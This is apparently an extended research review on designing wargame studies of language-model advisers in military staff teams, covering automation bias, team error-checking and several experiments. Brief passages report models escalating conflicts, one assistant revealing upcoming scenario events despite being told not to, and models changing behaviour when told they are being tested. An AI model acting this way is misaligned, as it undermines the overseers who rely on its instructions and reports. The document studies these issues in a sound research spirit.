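**Retrieval.** The model finds reports that bear on a question, such as how often boats have left the harbour this month. The officer who asked can check the reports it returns but will probably never notice one it missed. Human advisers also have to choose what to pass on. By the mid-1960s, American ambassadors were sending home 400,000 words a day by telegraph.

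**Summary.** A model could summarise the same report as "boats left harbour at night" or "armed boats deployed towards the convoy". The wording suggests what kind of situation the commander is in, but a summary contains no recommendation to accept or reject, so its influence is hard to see. To detect it, researchers may have to give different teams different summaries of the same facts.

The options a model drafts can narrow what the staff consider. If it drafts three plans and the convoy sails in all of them, the staff may stop considering a delay. A model can also widen the range of options, as the George Mason players' comments suggest, but a longer list takes more time to read. GPT-4 tried to cover nearly every angle on each turn, while the human committee concentrated on what it thought most urgent.

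**A single recommendation** is the easiest kind of advice to study, because researchers can see whether people followed it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had people manage simulated uninhabited vehicles with different amounts of help. Recommendations made their decisions faster and more accurate. People seemed to examine extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Withholding the recommendation to make officers think for themselves could therefore lead to worse decisions.

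**Criticism of a plan.** The staff has already formed a view before the model responds, so the model is less likely to set the starting point for the whole group. Its criticism may reveal a real flaw, but it may also lead a tired staff to abandon a good plan, since a language model can produce plausible objections to almost anything.

Findings about one kind of advice may not apply to another. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a simulated aid for avoiding collisions at sea, describes four factors that affect how much people depend on a decision aid: its reliability, the difficulty of the problem, how well people can understand what the aid is doing, and whether it only diagnoses the situation or also recommends what to do. Most earlier research on the first three used aids that only diagnosed. Such an aid would tell the convoy's staff that the boats are probably armed, but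 would not recommend sending a closer escort.

### What researchers must fix and report

Two teams using the same chatbot may have quite different advisers if the model version, instructions, documents, tools or interface differ. Researchers need to keep these the same for every assisted team, except any they are testing, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the study.

Military reports are often imprecise about which model version was used. Wolfe's report refers to "ChatGPT 4.0", which could mean GPT-4 or the later GPT-4o, and the Mountain Warfare Centre names its chatbot but not the model behind it. Even closely related models can behave differently. GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models in the experiment by Rivera's team, and Elbaum and Panter point out that it was the only one not trained on human feedback. Models from different vendors can differ just as much. Payne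 cites a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in games of cooperation, in which Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this left them much worse off. Pinning the model prevents version changes within a study, but the results may not hold for the model that replaces it.

A study should report the model's instructions in full, because they can produce behaviour that looks like the model's own. In the Arctic game, experts on Russia found ChatGPT too measured, and it never made a direct nuclear threat. But its instructions included a penalty for escalation, which Wolfe thinks partly explains the restraint. The instructions also required a short rationale, but not an explanation of why ChatGPT had rejected the alternatives, and the rationales mostly described what a move would achieve. An officer who received such advice would have little to check.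 Chupilkin showed that even a single sentence telling models that they are taking a test can affect their behaviour.

Researchers should publish the documents they give the model, or at least describe them in detail, and keep both their content and format fixed. Format can affect performance, as when the Joint Warfare Centre's AI did better with reformatted rules. A model with tools, such as a searchable ship register, will also make different mistakes from one that answers from memory. Recording each search lets researchers trace a bad answer to its source.

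The interface covers what officers see, when they see it and whether they can ask again. In the game at George Mason, GPT-4 did not answer some questions, and the organizers chose not to repeat them to keep the game realistic. An officer in a real headquarters would probably ask again, so this rule may have made GPT-4 look less useful than it would be there.

### Following advice and rejecting it

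Automation bias is following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows the advice is wrong, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Relying too much or too little on a system can be deadly. In 1988, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment*).

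Following wrong advice counts as automation bias only if the person had the means to spot the mistake. If every report in the headquarters wrongly lists the boats as unarmed and the model repeats this, an officer who accepts the claim has no way to spot the error and is not showing automation bias.

Calibrated reliance means relying on advice in proportion to how often it is right. Officers should therefore lean more on a model that is right nine times in ten than on one that is right six times in ten. Rejecting a recommendation helps only when the officer has some reason to think that particular recommendation is wrong. When there are two possible answers and no other evidence, an officer who always follows the better model is right 90 per cent of the time, while one who rejects a random tenth of its advice is right only 82 per cent of the time.

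To measure reliance, researchers have to plant both right and wrong advice in cases where they know the answer. If all the advice were right, an officer could get a perfect score by believing everything, and if it were all wrong, by believing nothing. Suppose each officer gets ten pieces of right advice and ten of wrong. One follows all the right advice and none of the wrong, while another follows five of each. Both have followed half the advice, so the overall rate would not show that the first judged it perfectly and the second did no better than chance.

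The proportion of wrong advice also matters. No headquarters would keep an adviser that was wrong half the time, and officers would soon stop listening to it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A realistic test of a good model therefore needs many decisions and few planted errors. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, 40 decisions will contain two errors on average.

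### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of error among future army officers. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point completed an online task. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or younger, had attended university, and had done the same task in a 2022 survey.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds without a time limit, they did ten rounds with a limit of either ten or seven seconds each. Parts of the aircraft were obscured, and in the hardest rounds one of the three features was completely hidden.

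In each round, participants gave a first answer, then usually received advice and could keep or change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and it was either right or wrong. Participants read that the source had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it. These three factors combine to make eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

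The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds and the public in 11.6 per cent. Summary tables in the same paper give 14 and 23 per cent, with no explanation of why they differ from the first figures. On either set of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

Cadets switched more often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) than when it was not (4.6 per cent), but whether the source was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Neither factor significantly affected how often the public switched. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they had read, but the experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the source described as tested was no more reliable than the other. The result therefore shows only that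 cadets respond to how a source is labelled.

To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues looked at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Automation bias: switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Algorithm aversion: did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

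The difference in automation bias between cadets and the public is statistically significant. It remained in a separate analysis that covered only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI. The predicted rate of following the wrong advice in that analysis was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The aversion figures are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the number of rounds is about what we would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who answered correctly at first, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms. If the cadets were as accurate as they were in practice, this would explain roughly 200 of the 229 cases.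 The paper's conclusion that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice is therefore doubtful.

The public's apparent bias may also be partly sensible, because people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, the public got only 52 per cent right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 per cent. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and in that time ChatGPT appeared and AI became much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps to explain the cadets' results but accept that they can't prove it.

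The experiment was very different from advising a staff. Each participant worked alone, looked at a picture for a few seconds and got a simple verdict from an algorithm that existed only as a description. A language model would give reasons and answer questions, which would give an officer more to check but could also make the advice more persuasive. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a staff officer might start from the model's draft. And the experiment couldn't detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't alert them. These could be the most common errors when officers rely on a model's summaries.

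### Stated trust and actual influence

The West Point results suggest that asking officers whether they trust a model, though much easier, is a poor substitute for planting wrong advice in a wargame and seeing whether they follow it. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, but the public followed wrong advice about twice as often.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied trust among more senior officers. In October 2023, students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in each one. Lushenko randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people had, how many civilians died and who regulated it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate each feature's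 separate effect.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower with the highest death toll than with the lowest. The greatest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a mixture of human and machine control. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether an adversary also used it.

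These officers evidently don't trust AI blindly. But Lushenko is interested in strategic decisions, and the officers read about battlefield technology used for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes should carry over to other levels of war, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Before rating the technology, the officers also learned how many people it had killed or saved, whereas a commander deciding whether to accept a recommendation doesn't know the outcome yet.

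Historical records offer evidence of actual influence, though only by human advisers. Jost and colleagues collected records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish (willing to favour force) each of the 1,134 participants was by comparing their backgrounds with those of people who had answered surveys on foreign policy. They then identified 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 of them conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force.

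Meetings in which hawkish advisers did more of the talking produced more conflictual decisions. The expected number of such decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 with the most dovish mix of advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish, holding other factors constant. The president's hawkishness had no clear effect, but eight presidents are too few to settle whether it matters. Advisers also influenced decisions during international crises.

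The study was observational, and presidents choose whom to appoint and invite. Jost and colleagues reduced the resulting bias by comparing meetings within the same administration and accounting for the agenda, but a president already leaning towards force could still have invited hawkish advisers. Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that advice is harmless because somebody else decides.

It also suggests that stopping a model from making recommendations wouldn't remove its slant. Hawkish advisers recommended conflict more often, but they also talked more about threats and violence and less about diplomacy. A model could do the same in a summary. Human advisers argue with one another, and some form of debate took place in 64 per cent of a sample of the meetings. But if the intelligence, operations and planning sections all use one model, the commander could hear the same slant from all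 three and mistake it for independent agreement.

Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Advisors* that leaders depend on advisers but also design the decision-making process to control their influence. For example, a commander could require the staff to write down its own plan before anyone opens the model's. Researchers could test this rule by randomly assigning it to half of the teams that use the model.

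## The staff team as the unit of study

Experiments on individuals, such as the one in which the West Point cadets each judged their aircraft alone, leave out what happens in a headquarters between a model's advice and the commander's order. An officer who gets bad advice from a model passes it on to colleagues, some of whom know things the officer doesn't, and one commander then accepts or rejects what reaches the briefing.

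This gap can be large. Suppose each officer has an even chance of spotting an error in a recommendation. If four officers check it independently, all of them miss the error about 6 per cent of the time. If three of them don't check because they assume the fourth has, the team misses it half the time. An experiment that tested the officers individually would find the same 50 per cent miss rate in both teams.

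### One bad recommendation, two outcomes

A five-person team in the convoy crisis might have an intelligence officer, an operations officer, a logistics officer, a chief of staff who coordinates their work, and a commander. At two in the morning, the operations officer asks the model for a plan. It recommends holding the convoy outside the strait for twelve hours, until a second escort arrives, but the ships only have enough fuel to wait for nine.

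Suppose the operations officer shows the draft to the other sections straight away. The logistics officer, who has just worked out the fuel requirements, objects. The chief of staff sends the plan back, and the commander eventually hears a version with a shorter wait and no second escort.

Now suppose the operations officer pastes the plan into the briefing without saying where it came from. The intelligence officer reads that nothing will move for twelve hours and puts off checking the boats. The logistics officer, a lieutenant in the first week of the job, assumes a major has already checked the fuel. To be safe, the lieutenant asks the same model whether the ships can carry out the plan, and the answer is yes. The chief of staff sees three sections working from the same plan and assumes each has checked it separately. The commander asks whether anyone disagrees, hears nothing and signs.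 At eleven the ships run short of fuel, with the escort still three hours away.

The model made the same mistake both times. The outcome depended on when the logistics officer saw the plan, whether that officer had done the calculation independently and dared to contradict someone senior, and whether the chief of staff knew that the apparent agreement came from a single model.

### Do teams catch more errors than individuals?

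Experiments on this have had conflicting results. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 326 online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They worked alone or in groups of two or three, and all saw predictions from an algorithm that was right only 57 per cent of the time. When the algorithm was wrong, groups ended up agreeing with it in 68 per cent of cases and individuals in 53 per cent. Groups also rejected its correct predictions less often, so their overall accuracy was about the same as individuals'. In the chat logs, some groups opened with the algorithm's answer and others used it to settle an argument.

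*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone and found no advantage for the crews. They were just as likely to miss events that an automated aid failed to report and to follow its directions when other information contradicted them. These mistakes were common. A related experiment in *Automation*, a NASA report by Skitka, gave students working alone an aid that issued six wrong directions. On average they followed about four, although they knew their other instruments were always accurate.

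Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite. They gave logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six teams of four, with a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of 19 puzzles. The chatbot misled the teams less than it misled the individuals. The teams finished with 75 to 79 per cent correct and the individuals with 69 per cent, but six teams are too few to settle the question.

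Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A student who solves a puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, but nobody in a chatroom can prove that a defendant will reoffend. Staff work includes both kinds of problem, since calculating fuel is like solving the puzzle and judging what the fast boats intend is like predicting what the defendant will do. If this explanation is correct, staffs will catch a model's arithmetic errors but pass along its misreadings of the adversary. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds of error in the model's advice.

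Evidence from professional teams is thin. According to *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, team discussion may have contributed to an algorithm's success, but the researchers could not compare teams with individuals directly.

### Divided knowledge, rank and responsibility

Everyone in Chiang's groups saw the same case, whereas staff officers each hold different information. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, reproduced this by asking 138 groups of three to choose among job candidates. Each member held facts that the others lacked, so a group had to pool them to identify the best candidate. Fifteen of the 46 groups without a model chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 both when a model wrote to each member privately and when it wrote to the whole group. The model, which also lacked the answer, summarised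 the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an emerging consensus.

Groups with the shared model disclosed an average of 2.3 useful private facts, compared with 1.7 in groups with no model. Groups with private assistance averaged 1.9, and chance could explain the difference between them and the groups with no model. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from the scoring. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and both kinds of assistance made unanimous votes more likely. A commander doesn't need a unanimous staff, and a model that encourages agreement could do harm when the staff is agreeing on a mistake.

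Rank affects who shares what they know. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, set up 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI system posted counterarguments of its own, the atmosphere and people's satisfaction improved. In another version, juniors could also send the system private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The juniors took part more but felt less safe. These ranks lasted for one session, so a lieutenant whose next posting depends on the colonel might behave quite differently.

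Senior officers can also block good advice. Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, imagine a colonel who orders a major to stop consulting a model and to put the colonel's own plan on a slide. This is another reason for studies to plant good advice as well as bad.

A team can assign someone to challenge the model. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot that argued against the group's majority had no significant effect on how well the group used an AI's recommendations, but one that argued against the recommendation itself and answered the members' replies helped. The people who worked with this second chatbot rated their own performance lowest, although their groups performed best.

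Dissent can also come from a second AI system. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AI systems. When a panel largely agreed, people relied on it too much, and a single dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform. If all sections of a staff use the same model, the staff may have no such dissenter.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers used simulated flights to test whether holding pilots accountable makes them check automation more carefully. Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, though careful pilots may simply be more likely to say so. Telling a wargame player "you are responsible" may therefore not reproduce the effect of real command, where the commander answers for the decision.

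### The Army War College games

The US Army War College has published some of the closest observations of officers using a model adviser as a team. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game held on 18 July 2025 for a course that trains officers for the staffs of theatre armies, the Army's regional headquarters. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at first, but as soon as they allowed it, the team asked it for a solution.

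Donovan's plan ignored limits on resources, but it looked sound and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised it wouldn't work. One of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing the plan.

The episode shows that a team of officers can accept a flawed plan from a model and use it in a game. It can't show how often this happens, or whether the model made it more likely, since staffs without a model also write plans they can't supply. The remark came from one player, so it doesn't show how much the others trusted the system. The players also found the flaw themselves, so the game is an example of a team correcting a model as well as following one. A study would need to record when each member first had doubts and what happened when they spoke up.

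In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course drafted an American policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation, so this group evidently did not simply adopt the model's first answer. But nobody raised Taiwan, which was also missing from the scenario, the students' papers and Donovan's answers. The lead facilitator said student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it stopped being a popular news topic.

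Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason about situations without precedent. Taiwan is a poor test of that claim because it is among the most familiar subjects in writing about US-China conflict. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, which Wilcox co-wrote, had warned two months before the games that poorly implemented models would suppress novelty. The facilitator's remark suggests that students overlook Taiwan even without a model. Donovan didn't correct this existing omission, though it might have if someone had asked what the proposal was missing.

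This gap is still worth studying because colleagues who all share it can't fill it by reviewing each other's work. Researchers could leave an important consideration out of every team's briefing and compare how many teams raise it with and without a model.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence "anecdotal and experiential". Scale AI, which makes Donovan, similarly complains in *Agentic Warfare* that experiments with AI in wargames have produced promising pilots but "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or procurement.

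### The Marine Corps exercises

A team may also hardly use its model. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model in four of its five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year. The students used it most at the start of planning, while analysing the mission, and less while developing and comparing courses of action.

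Students were keener to use the model outside their own field. An artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he was much more eager to consult it when he had to play a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialties and often found the model's answers redundant. Students also tended to ask each other instead of the model. Many were enthusiastic at first but had little experience with such tools, and became frustrated when they couldn't get useful answers.

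The data came from surveys and the vendor's usage figures, which can show when students used the model but not whether it improved their plans. Students who kept using it in the later steps reported better answers. They may have become more skilled, or the students who were getting poor answers may have stopped using it, as Chapa and Cantu suggest.

A team with access to a model may not take its advice. If assisted and unassisted teams perform equally well, the model may have been useless or the assisted teams may have ignored it. A record of every question and answer would distinguish between these explanations. Jensen and Tadross describe an earlier pilot at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting in which the designers catalogued the students' questions, many of which were about economics and the adversary's doctrine.

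### Who should take part

Students and cadets are the easiest people to recruit, but they may use a model more than experienced staff do and check it less well. Wrong advice misled the West Point cadets less often than the public, and *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a smaller gap between practising tutors and online participants in decisions about tutoring. When an AI gave a wrong verdict without explanation, the tutors got the answer wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online participants 76 per cent. When the AI explained its answer in writing, however, the two groups did not differ significantly. Language models usually give reasons, so researchers shouldn't assume that expertise will protect a staff from a well-argued mistake.

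A model may also help students more than experienced staff. In the experiment by Natali and colleagues, the weakest performers improved most with the chatbot. A study of students in unfamiliar posts could therefore exaggerate both how much a model helps and how often it misleads people. Students are good enough for testing the game and for comparisons such as private versus shared access to the model. An estimate meant to guide a real headquarters should come from serving staff in their own specialties, and a study of national decisions needs people who have advised on such decisions.

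Experienced people are willing to take part in such studies. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games held in early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the leaders of a nuclear-armed state defending an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers divided them at random between two rooms and scripted the rival's moves, so everyone faced the same three rounds of escalation. The rooms differed only in what the players knew about the rival's AI capabilities.

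This made no significant difference to their first responses. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the players who didn't know its AI capabilities chose more aggressive military action, though they stayed below the nuclear threshold. The games don't measure the effect of advice, because the organisers varied the rival's AI, not the players' own. CSIS also acknowledges that the sample was small and that differences in age, sex and type of experience could have affected the results. The players recorded individual choices but discussed the crisis in groups, so 29 people provided far fewer than 29 independent observations. Still, the games show that senior practitioners will accept random assignment, and Lamparth's team later recruited many more people from the same field.

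Participants need to practise with the exact tool before the game, or the study will measure how well they cope with unfamiliar software. In the School of Advanced Warfighting pilot, the developers taught students how the model used its sources and how to question it. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to see models fail during training. A reasonable standard would be for each participant to have obtained a useful answer, caught a planted error and found something the model left out. Finding omissions may be the hardest to teach, since training in Skitka's crew experiment reduced how many wrong directions people followed but not how many unreported events they missed.

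Intact teams, whose members already work together, seem more realistic than ad hoc ones, but none of these experiments compared the two. Members of an intact team know whose figures to trust, and a junior officer knows whether the commander tolerates objections. This knowledge could help them catch a model's mistake or lead them to keep quiet about it. Chapa and Cantu point out that military planning teams are temporary groups drawn from different parts of a staff, so an ad hoc team can be realistic for a study of planning. An intact team is the better choice for studying a standing watch that handles a crisis overnight.

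Filling some of the staff posts with models would save officers' scarce time, but it would distort the discussion under study. According to *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of models conform more and settle on an answer earlier than human groups. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), simulated groups also agreed more often than the people they were imitating, though they agreed too little on a subjective task. Lamparth and colleagues found that their simulated teams couldn't reflect the players' backgrounds, which is a serious flaw if researchers want to know how a logistics officer reacts to a bad fuel plan.

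### A minimum team

Five people are enough to include divided knowledge, review, rank and a single decision-maker. The roles could be as follows.

| Role | Information only this person receives at first | May query the model | Sees the model's output | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | Reports on the adversary | Yes | All of it | The intelligence estimate |
| Operations officer | Position and readiness of forces | Yes | All of it | The draft courses of action |
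| Logistics officer | Fuel, supplies and repairs | Yes | All of it | A statement that each plan is feasible |
| Chief of staff | The commander's priorities and timetable | No | All of it | The briefing |
| Commander | Orders from higher command | No | What the staff includes in the briefing | The final order |

The chief of staff should outrank the three section officers, and at least one of those officers should be clearly junior to the others. These should be the players' real ranks. With a smaller team, one person would have to both request and review the model's advice, or the commander would have to do the staff's work.

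If a team shares a log of the model's answers, the logistics officer can see the operations officer's plan before the briefing, and the chief of staff can notice when three sections have asked the model the same question. But a lieutenant may not want a colonel to read a naive question. Researchers could give some teams a shared log and others private access, while keeping a full record of both for themselves.

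The separate signatures show where an error got through. If the model's plan needs twelve hours of fuel and the logistics officer signs it as feasible, the logistics review failed. If the logistics officer refuses to sign and the chief of staff still puts the plan in the briefing, the failure was the chief of staff's.

Keeping the commander away from the model makes the staff's influence easier to measure, but some real systems deliver options to commanders directly. Researchers studying those systems should also run a version in which the commander can query the model. The commander could then use it to check the staff's work, or arrive at the briefing already committed to the model's plan, which would make it harder for a lieutenant to raise a concern about fuel.

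## Realistic information and time pressure

Organisers of crisis experiments usually give all players the same written scenario at the same time. It is accurate and contains what they need for their decision. In a real crisis, officers work from reports that arrive late, leave things out and contradict one another, and they often have to decide before the next report comes in.

Information flow means who receives what, when, in what form and how reliable it is. In the convoy crisis, the intelligence officer hears over a bad radio link at two in the morning that fast boats have left the harbour. The report is right about the boats, but the crew of the aircraft that spotted them couldn't see whether they carried weapons. Half an hour later the commander gets the news as one line on a slide, with no mention of the poor visibility. A study that gives both officers the same typed paragraph at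 the start removes much of the staff's work.

### What a complete scenario hides

A model works only from what somebody has given it. Suppose an engineer telephones the logistics officer to say that one ship's fuel is contaminated, so the convoy can wait six hours instead of nine. Unless somebody types this in, the model will keep planning for nine. A study that gives the model the full scenario from the start removes this problem, so it makes the model look better than it would in a headquarters. It could also make the model look worse, because a model's clearest advantage is that it can get through more text than a staff has time for, and five officers can read a four-page scenario without help.

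Dividing the facts among team members also lets researchers track which ones get shared. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, each candidate had ten ratings. All three members of a group saw four of them, and each member alone saw two more. Each member's own ratings pointed to a different candidate. The researchers read all 3,655 messages written by participants and noted which rating each one mentioned. On average, groups shared fewer than half of the six private facts about the best candidate, with or without a model. A wargame designer could similarly divide facts about fuel, escorts and radar tracks so that each officer's facts favour a different plan, then count how many facts reach the commander.

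Those groups had only 30 ratings to consider and no hard deadline. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an earlier study of models that help groups make decisions, lists time pressure and the total amount of information among the factors that could change how much the models help.

### The Bundeswehr experiment

Real crisis reports are mostly classified, but public news can be just as contradictory. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich gave soldiers limited time to work through a pile of news articles about the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, which killed at least 86 people on 4 April 2017. All sides agree that sarin escaped. The American, British, French and German governments say the Syrian air force dropped it, while Syria, Russia and Iran say an ordinary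 bomb hit an insurgent gas store.

The researchers collected 50 articles. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing (in stock market news, for example), and a third were unrelated to it. All 50 contained the keywords "Syria" and "poison gas", so a search for those words could not separate the useful articles from the distractors.

The participants were 30 serving soldiers on a master's course in intelligence and security studies. Nitzl and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with or without AI and later excluded one for technical reasons, which left 14 soldiers with AI and 15 in the control group. Both groups used the same browser interface. For the soldiers with AI, it answered questions in ordinary language with links to its sources, summarised each paragraph in a sentence, and labelled names, places and dates. The control group had a keyword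 search instead of the question answering, saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary, and had no labels. This is a much better control than a team working on paper would have been, because neither the screen layout nor the digital format of the articles can have caused a difference between the groups.

All the soldiers had 30 minutes, shown on a visible timer. For the first 25, they answered a military leader's questions in a few key points. They had to cite at least one source for each answer so that they couldn't rely on guesses or memories of a famous event. In the last five minutes, they rated how likely various statements were and how confident they felt in their ratings. Seven experienced military analysts produced the answer key by doing the same task with the control group's version and no time limit, which took them an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes.

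The assisted soldiers scored significantly higher overall. Their advantage was largest on questions with short factual answers, such as "insurgents" or a number between 100 and 400, and smaller on factual questions with longer answers, such as which weapons the United States used in its retaliatory strike. They had no significant advantage on questions that called for an argument from ambiguous sources. Their estimates of likelihood were closer to the experts' than the control group's were, but they were no more confident than the control group. Both groups were less confident than the experts.

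Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI's value falls as questions become more complex and ambiguous. That is plausible, but less well supported than the overall gain. With 29 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both groups also answered fewer questions as the 25 minutes ran out, and two of the three blocks without a significant gain came late in the list. The third came near the beginning, so time pressure can't fully explain the pattern.

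Two trick questions asked for information that was not in the articles. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike, when none had. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and there were none. The AI search answered both wrongly. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that could answer the question.

The assisted soldiers nevertheless outscored the control group on all but one question in the first part, so on at least one of the trick questions they did better than people who had never seen the AI's wrong answer. The difference may be due to chance, but people don't always repeat a tool's errors. However, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect in its title occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. For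 an intelligence officer, "we don't know" is often the correct answer, so every study of advice should include questions that can't be answered from the available reports.

The experiment doesn't show how much time AI saves. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that it points to savings because the assisted soldiers took 30 minutes and the experts took almost four hours. But a timer stopped the soldiers at 30 minutes, while the experts could take as long as they liked. The soldiers also worked alone. They had all 50 articles from the start, so the experiment reproduces the volume and contradictions of reports in a crisis, but not the wait for more to arrive.

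### An assistant linked to a live simulation

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested a language model's advice in a situation that changed while people worked. The researchers came from the simulation company CAE and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Participants guarded a sensitive site next to a waterway with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Possible threats appeared on a map at set times. Participants had to send a unit to identify each one, then send the right unit to deal with it. A suspicious figure might turn out to be a lost civilian who needed the guard's help.

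The assistant combined three OpenAI models. At the start, o1 took about two minutes to write a plan for the whole scenario. Whenever the simulation's event log changed, the smaller o1-mini turned that plan into a suggested next step within about ten seconds. GPT-4o answered questions. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, each played one quiet and one busy session with the assistant, and one of each without it. Quiet sessions had five threats, one after another, while busy sessions had 14, which could overlap. An eye tracker recorded where people looked.

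| | Quiet, no assistant | Quiet, with assistant | Busy, no assistant | Busy, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |

In the busy sessions, participants investigated about two fewer of the 14 threats with the assistant than without it, a statistically significant drop. This may be because, according to the eye tracker, they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, which cut the time they spent watching the simulation by roughly a quarter. They rarely asked it anything and mostly just answered yes or no to its prompts. They trusted it less when they were busy, though they might have needed it most then, and they felt more rushed with it than without it.

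Price and colleagues conclude that performance was comparable with and without the assistant. This fits the figures for resolved threats but not those for investigated ones. The losses may also reflect this assistant more than model advisers in general. It presented dense text in a command window to people who were still learning the simulation. Nearly every threat also called for the same response, sending a suitable unit and leaving it there, so the assistant had little to advise on. A staff with an hour to prepare a plan would have time to read a paragraph, unlike a person guarding a gate.

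Some of the assistant's faults came from the information it was given. It had no data on where the units were, so it could rank threats only by their descriptions. o1 also wrote its plan from the file that listed every threat in the session, so participants who asked what would happen next could sometimes get an answer, although the developers had told the assistant not to give one. Other faults came from the models themselves. The assistant once claimed that more armed units were available when its instructions listed only one.

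### Deadlines, workload, fatigue and long crises

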